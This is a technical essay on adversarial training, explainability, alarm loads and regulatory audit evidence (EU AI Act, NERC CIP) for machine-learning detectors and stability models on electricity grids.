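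Adversarial training changes a neural network's weights but not its structure, so a black box remains a black box. In a simple linear detector, the training should make the explanation shorter. Let the score be w·x, with y = +1 for an attack and −1 for normal operation. The worst perturbation under the maximum norm lowers y(w·x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the inner search has an exact solution:

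min over w of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L( y(w·x) − ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| ) ]

Adversarial training penalizes every nonzero weight in a linear detector. With ε = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 reduces the classification margin by 0.05 on every record, so a reading that adds less than that on average is usually not worth using. The trained detector therefore tends to rely on fewer readings. Deep networks have no such exact formula, but some experiments suggest a similar effect.

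Around 2019, image-recognition researchers reported that the gradients of robust models show shapes people recognise, while those of ordinary models look more like noise. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) says that adversarial training often makes image features easier to interpret, but warns that this does not hold for every kind of data. With other data, it can make a model's behaviour harder to explain and explanations less faithful to the model.

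*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) measures explanations by their size, which does not depend on human taste. A formal explanation is a set of pixels that, if held fixed, guarantees the model's answer even when the other pixels change within a set limit. For correctly classified handwritten digits, explanations averaged 177 pixels for an ordinary network and 128 for an adversarially trained one. These averages exclude images on which no change within the limit could alter the answer. Such images made up 4 per cent of the sample before adversarial training and 52.3 per cent after.

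Evidence from time series is scarcer. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) used LSTM-type networks on records of students' behaviour in online courses. Adversarial training with FGSM or PGD preserved accuracy and produced explanations with fewer important features. In two courses the explanations also varied significantly less. However, the adversarially trained networks tended to overfit when training data was limited, as records of attacks on grids often are. In one course they also gave more weight to the early weeks than the ordinary networks did, so the training can change which features matter as well as how many.

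These results do not support the claim that adversarial training makes models harder to understand, but they come from studies of images and student records. Hoque and colleagues report SHAP values only for their ordinary forest, so it is unclear whether adversarial training reduced the forest's reliance on the packet count. Their code is public, so checking this would take little work.

A shorter explanation may also be worse on a grid, because a stealthy injection is sometimes visible only in the relation between several readings, and an attribution that highlights two meters could hide that relation. If adversarial training lowers a detector's accuracy on clean data, it may also give operators more false alarms to explain.

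### Can an attacker mislead the explanation?

In the three-bus example, the attacker made the explanation point to a correct meter just by freezing a reading at its usual value, with no knowledge of the explanation method. Attackers can also target explanations deliberately. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* describes small changes to an input that greatly alter the explanation without changing the model's prediction. On a grid, such a change could send a crew to the wrong substation even though the detector raised a correct alarm.

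*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) examines this weakness in time series models and notes that researchers have studied the robustness of explanations much more for images and text.

A dishonest supplier poses a different risk. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) cites Slack and colleagues, who showed that SHAP and LIME can be manipulated. LIME fits a simple linear model to a detector's outputs for inputs similar to one record. Both methods query the model with artificial inputs that often look different from real data. A supplier could build a model that detects these inputs and gives harmless-looking outputs for them, but behaves differently on real records. An intruder who can only alter meter readings could not do this.

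Standard adversarial training penalises only wrong outputs, so a model's explanation may still change under attack while its output stays correct. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) adds guidance on the explanation during training. Under a PGD attack, heatmaps from an ordinary image model scattered across the background, while those from the guided model stayed on the dog in the picture. The visual comparison covers only three images. To adapt the method to a grid, someone would have to specify which readings should matter for each kind of attack.

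### How many alarms can an operator check?

Hoque and colleagues' detector for control traffic has a false-alarm rate of 2.4 per cent, which amounts to about six false alarms in an eight-hour shift. The researchers warn of alarm fatigue and say that a detector in real use would need a much lower rate.

Six alarms seem few by industry standards. ABB's vendor page *Tens, hundreds or thousands?* cites a guideline of at most two alarms in ten minutes, or 96 in a shift, and reports that operators in power generation typically receive 2,000 a day, about 14 every ten minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* mentions an experiment that found no effect on operators below ten alarms in ten minutes.

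But a possible intrusion takes longer to check than a routine high-temperature alarm. If each took 20 minutes, six would take two hours of the shift. They would also add to a long-standing excess of alarms. *Survey on excessive alarms* (Prince, Wollenberg and Bertoignolli, 1989) found that most respondents from the power industry already considered the number of alarms excessive, particularly in emergencies. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017) found that both the number and the complexity of alarms were still growing.

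The share of alarms that are real may matter more than the total number. In Hoque and colleagues' test data, about 9 per cent of the windows contained an attack, and their recall figures imply that roughly 65 per cent of the alarms were correct. Attacks are far rarer on a working grid. If an intruder replayed old messages for one hour a year and the detector caught 87 per cent of the affected windows, it would raise 26 correct alarms and about 6,300 false ones that year, so about one alarm in 240 would be real.

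An operator can reasonably ignore a detector that raises so many false alarms, however well its alarms are explained. Explanations could still help operators dismiss each false alarm faster, but this would not be enough under randomised smoothing, which had a false-alarm rate of 9.1 per cent on half-second windows.

### Would a simpler model solve the problem?

One option is to use a model that people can read directly. Hoque and colleagues needed SHAP to explain their random forest, because a person can follow one decision tree but not 300 at once. The readable models in their study were less accurate. A tree with at most two tests in a row reached an F1 score of 0.77 at recognising falsified readings, while the forest scored 1.00. A linear model averaged 0.79 on later data, compared with 0.88 for the forest.

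A simpler model can be harder to attack. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) compared models that predict the emotion in a piece of music. One, a concept bottleneck model, estimates qualities that a person can understand and bases its prediction on them. All the models performed similarly on clean data, but under attack the concept bottleneck model's errors stayed much lower than those of the black-box models without adversarial training. This may not hold for grids, where the random forest proved vulnerable to attackers who adapted to it.

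Alarms from physical checks can be easier to explain than alarms from either kind of model. Fung and colleagues note in their comparison of attribution methods that detectors built on equations suit power grids and have less need for attribution. For example, a residual check can show that the flows into a bus do not match the flows out of it, which an engineer can verify with a calculator. Physical checks can replace a learned detector only for some attacks, because they miss others.

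### Models that refer uncertain cases

The other reply is to let a model abstain when its confidence is low. In a random forest, confidence is the share of trees that vote for the winning class, so 195 votes out of 300 give a confidence of 0.65. In Hoque and colleagues' study, the forest's confidence averaged 0.65 for wrong answers and 0.93 for correct ones. The next table shows the results of referring the windows with the lowest confidence to someone else. The last column assumes two windows a second and the same share of referrals in use.

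| Windows referred | Macro-F1 on the rest | Referrals per day |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.956 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.985 | 17,280 |
| 20% | 0.993 | 34,560 |
| 30% | 0.997 | 51,840 |

Referring a fifth of the windows removed 88 per cent of the errors, but that fifth came to 34,560 windows a day, more than any team of analysts could examine. The forest already used the physical measurements, so the referred windows had to go to a human analyst or a slower verification process.

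Abstention is more practical when an automatic check can use data that the model does not use. For the detector that reads only message headers, a program could check low-confidence windows against the physical measurements and alert an operator only if the two disagreed. How useful this is depends partly on how many normal windows have low confidence, which the paper does not report.

Hoque and colleagues also expect abstention to identify stealthy injections that do not show up in network features or residuals. That seems wrong, because the model computes its confidence from the same data as its answer, and these injections leave those data unchanged. Sending every uncertain window to a physical check would catch such an injection only by chance, and only if the check used more than residuals.

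An attacker can also aim for confident misclassifications. In the experiments on the 14-bus grid, the evolution strategy kept the candidates that the forest misclassified most confidently, so a confidence threshold would probably let many of them through. The abstention results come from data without such attacks. An attacker might instead flood the analysts with uncertain windows to keep them busy during a real intrusion.

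## What evidence would auditors and regulators need?

While an operator wants to know why an alarm has gone off, an auditor wants to know whether there is adequate evidence that the system resists attacks and that its owner keeps it under control. The auditor may work for a regulator, an outside assessor or the utility itself.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 20 years of attacks and defences, distinguishes robustness, safety and governance. Robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs under a defined threat model. Safety is a property of the whole system, including its fallbacks, so a robust model can still be part of an unsafe system if nobody has planned what happens when the model fails. Governance is a property of the organisation. It provides no technical assurance by itself, but it obliges someone to produce and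 check the evidence.

Feature attribution explains a model's output for one record, so it doesn't show an auditor whether the model is robust. A claim of robustness also covers the altered records that an attacker might substitute for that one. A model could have a sensible explanation for every correct answer on clean data and still fail under attack. Explanations can still give an auditor something to investigate, as they did with the recording sessions in Hoque and colleagues' data.

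### Which grid models the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which under Annex III include AI intended for use as a safety component in the supply of electricity. An amendment of July 2026 redefined "safety component", and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new wording. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for optimisation, efficiency or convenience do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

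Whether a model is high-risk also depends on who uses it. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the European Commission's draft guidelines apply the electricity category to companies that a member state has identified as critical entities. The same model could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission operator but not at a small supplier.

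The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, classifies several uses close to those in this field.

| Use of the AI system | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | yes |
| Detecting anomalies for a human operator to check | no |
| Warning the control centre of a possible outage, as one precaution among several | no |
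| Forecasting grid imbalances | no |
| Monitoring grid communication networks for intrusions | no |

The first two rows differ little, since both systems find anomalies and inform a person. The fourth row is also debatable. The Commission accepts that a bad imbalance forecast can affect grid stability, but excludes the system because it sees no direct link to harm. That is hard to reconcile with the part of the definition that covers any component whose failure endangers people. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, four days before the new definition took effect. The examples may well change in the final version, which the Florence School expects by the end of the year.

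### A stability assessor that can disconnect customers

Suppose a transmission operator uses a neural network that predicts voltage collapse after a fault and automatically disconnects some customers to prevent it. The purpose of this load shedding is to prevent harm. The network would almost certainly be high-risk if the operator is a critical entity.

Article 13, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 13*, would then require the system to be transparent enough for the operator to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name.

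Article 14's requirements for human oversight, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include awareness of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), the ability to override the system and a way to stop it in a safe state. For load shedding, oversight has to mean deciding in advance when the system may act. Stopping it safely also means handing control to conventional relays, because just switching it off would leave the grid without load-shedding protection.

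Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its cybersecurity provisions list adversarial examples among AI-specific attacks, alongside poisoned training data. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that defences must be appropriate to the risks and circumstances. Article 15 does not specify an attack method, attack budget or pass mark. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform technical standards and methods of measurement. Until such standards exist, a provider has to choose and justify its own threat model.

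The system may go into use without an independent audit. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance without an outside body, although the Commission can change this. National authorities can still examine the system and its documents later.

A checklist can make such a self-assessment look stronger than it is. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* suggests yes-or-no items, such as whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests, and a provider that had tested only against FGSM could truthfully answer yes to that item.

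Under the amended Act, a high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. One condition is that the product's declaration of conformity demonstrates the protection Article 15 requires, so the provider still needs evidence about adversarial examples.

### An intrusion detector

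The second case is a detector that monitors network traffic and alerts a security analyst. Under Recital 55 of the AI Act, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines make the same distinction. The detector is therefore outside Annex III and needs no evidence under Articles 13 to 15, though other EU cybersecurity laws still apply to the operator.

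The draft's example of a system used "solely" for cybersecurity analyses network traffic and operates independently of the equipment controlling the grid. Hoque and colleagues' detector also reads physical measurements. If its alarm automatically disconnected a substation or removed readings from state estimation, it would be hard to argue that the detector's only purpose was cybersecurity. A detector of false meter readings is a borderline case even without automatic action, because its output can influence decisions about grid stability.

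Much of the research on adversarial training for grids concerns detectors. These are among the models that attackers have the most reason to evade, yet the Act may require the least evidence about them.

### When the duties begin

The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The amendment cites the delay in preparing technical standards as one reason.

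The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly from then on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The exemption for older systems could discourage improvements. If adding adversarial training to an old stability model counted as a significant design change, it would require more paperwork than leaving the model undefended.

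### What North American rules require

The binding rules in North America concern the computer systems that run a model more than the model's behaviour. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards, which become enforceable in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards cover systems whose failure or misuse could affect the bulk grid within 15 minutes, which probably includes the stability assessor. They also cover systems that monitor electronic access to that equipment, which usually includes the intrusion detector.

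One of these standards, CIP-010, covers configuration changes. For systems with a medium or high impact on the grid, a utility must keep a baseline record of the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Staff must authorise and document changes to the baseline, identify which security controls a change could affect, and check afterwards that those controls still work. At high-impact sites they must also test the change before it goes live, where this is technically feasible. Separate vulnerability assessments are due at least every 15 months.

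These tests cover things such as access permissions and open ports. A retrained model could pass all of them and still fail under a ten-step PGD attack. CIP-010 does not mention model weights, so utilities have to decide whether a new weights file alone counts as a software change.

CIP-015, which FERC approved in 2025, requires utilities to detect anomalous activity inside certain control-system networks. The standard doesn't specify a detection method, so a utility could comply by using a learned detector without showing that it is robust to adversarial attacks.

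The best-known publications on machine learning itself are advisory. In 2024, NERC issued a white paper on AI in real-time operations, and the Department of Energy published an assessment of AI in critical energy infrastructure that lists poisoning and evasion attacks among the risks. Neither document requires utilities to test for these attacks. General frameworks are also voluntary, including the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Tekeste and colleagues relate both to research on adversarial attacks.

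| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | binding, with the Annex III duties due from 2 December 2027 |
| Recitals of the AI Act | guide interpretation but create no duties of their own |
| Commission guidelines on high-risk systems | advisory, still in draft |
| EU harmonised standards | voluntary, but following them creates a presumption of compliance |
| NERC reliability standards | binding in the United States after FERC approval |
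| NERC white paper and Department of Energy assessment | advisory |
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires them |

### What each kind of evidence proves

With so little detail in the rules, an auditor has to judge which evidence supports which claim.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score on later, unaltered data | how often the model errs in ordinary use | how it behaves under attack |
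| Score under a fixed attack | resistance to that attack at that budget | stronger searches and other attacks |
| Adaptive testing | testers with stated knowledge and effort found few or no ways past the defence | attackers with more skill or time |
| Certificate | no change within a stated set alters the output for certified records | changes outside the set, and whether the output was right |
| Explanation | which inputs influenced one output | all other records |
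| Logs of data and training | which data, code and settings produced the model in use | whether that model resists attacks |

Adaptive testing is probably the most useful evidence for a large grid model, because certificates that cover realistic attacks are rare. Its value depends on how hard the testers tried to break the model. Tekeste and colleagues recommend describing the attack settings, reporting clean and robust accuracy together, and stating the limits on queries and computation. An auditor should also check that the testers attacked the final weights.

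The number of test records also matters. If n independent tests produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 tests without a failure, and below 0.1 per cent about 3,000. Vignes and colleagues' detector caught 87 of 90 attacks under FGSM, which is compatible with a true recall between about 91 and 99 per cent. These limits assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones, so even a million records altered by a weak search would not show how often the detector misses stronger attacks.

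Alsaidlani and colleagues point out that an attack on a controller has to be evaluated inside the feedback loop, because each action changes the next readings. Testing a model that acts on the grid against stored records is therefore not enough, even with a strong attack. For the stability assessor, the test must also simulate what happens after it disconnects customers. They also cite interviews with industrial teams, which often lacked tools to deal with threats to machine learning, so a utility may need outside help to produce this evidence.

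The other evidence in the table depends on logs. Without a log linking each test to a particular weights file, an auditor cannot tell whether the tested model is the one in service. An auditor can also use logs to check whether someone shuffled the records before splitting them into training and test sets.

### A sample audit file

The table below shows the main entries for a fictional stability assessor on a 345-kilovolt grid with 39 monitored buses. All the figures are invented.

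| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | predict voltage collapse after a fault and trigger load shedding |
| Model and data | fingerprint of the weights file, training code, data from 2023 to 2025, and test data from 2026 |
| Threat model | attacker knows the weights and can falsify voltages from up to 12 buses, but cannot alter the training data |
| Budget | 0.05 p.u. per voltage reading, or about 17 kilovolts |
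| Attacks tried | random changes, PGD with 50 steps and five restarts, DeepFool, a universal perturbation, and an adaptive search with 10,000 queries per record |
| Choice of buses | the 12 most damaging found by a separate search |
| Worst result | 31 of 1,000 unstable cases missed under the adaptive search |
| Clean accuracy | 99.5% before adversarial training, 98.9% after |
| False alarms | 0.4% of stable cases before, 1.0% after |
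| Feedback test | 500 simulated faults in which the model's actions change the grid |
| Retraining triggers | a new line or large generator, false alarms above 1.5% over a year, or a credible attack outside the threat model |
| Fallback | relays that disconnect customers at fixed voltage thresholds |
| Responsibility | named people who can approve a model or switch to the fallback |

Stating the budget in kilovolts lets an engineer without machine-learning experience judge it. Song and colleagues' limit of 0.2 p.u. would be 69 kilovolts on this grid, a change that might draw attention even without a learned detector.

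Auditors also need the false-alarm rates converted into numbers of needless disconnections. If the grid has 200 disturbances a year, almost all of them stable, the hardened model disconnects customers needlessly about twice a year and the original model slightly less than once, a difference of about 1.2 events a year. If a serious attack on the voltage readings happened once in 20 years, the operator would accept about 24 extra disconnections for each attack that the training helps to withstand. That could be worthwhile if the attack would otherwise cause a regional blackout. An auditor can't decide whether it is worthwhile from the model's scores, but can check that someone made the comparison and accepted the result.

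### Does every retraining need fresh approval?

Retraining changes the weights, so part of the audit file immediately becomes out of date. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page lists changes of operating system or software architecture as examples. Systems that continue to learn in use are exempt if the provider defined the changes beforehand and included them in the original assessment.

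Monthly retraining of a grid model fits neither description neatly. The architecture stays the same, but the model doesn't adapt automatically, because engineers collect new data, train a replacement and install it. A provider could describe this procedure in the first assessment and argue that each replacement is a planned change. The argument seems reasonable for routine updates but weaker if the new model uses data from different meters or has a different threat model. The boundary is still under discussion, including in CERRE's issue paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

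A grid operator that substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The amended Act then requires the original provider to share technical documentation and known failure modes, and to give access for testing.

One view is that existing change control is enough. Utilities already authorise, test and record changes to relay settings and control software, and they can treat a new weights file the same way. If a separate approval took three months, a model retrained every month would always be out of date when it entered service. The delay could do more harm than the occasional bad update, particularly after the grid's layout changes.

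The opposing view is that retraining differs from an ordinary software change. An engineer can read the few altered lines in a program, but comparing two sets of weights reveals little about how the models differ. Retraining can also remove robustness while improving clean accuracy, as happens in catastrophic overfitting, and such a model would pass conventional tests. New training data might contain records that an attacker planted.

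The second argument is right about the tests, but it does not show that a regulator must approve every update. Existing change control could handle routine retraining if it included attacks on the new weights and a check of the new data. The computation is manageable, since attacking 1,000 records with 50 PGD steps and five restarts takes 250,000 gradient calculations, or about 13 minutes at three milliseconds each. Simulating the feedback loop and repeating the adaptive search would take longer, but a utility could automate much of that work too. A new purpose, threat model or set of inputs would still justify a full assessment.

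The acceptance rule should compare each new model with the one in the original assessment. If each model may instead score half a percentage point below its predecessor, twelve monthly updates could lower accuracy by six points without breaking the rule. Engineers could also retrain until a model passes by luck. If an inadequate model has a 5 per cent chance of passing, 20 independent attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass. The log should therefore include failed attempts as well as the model that entered service, and the final test should use data that was not used to choose that model.
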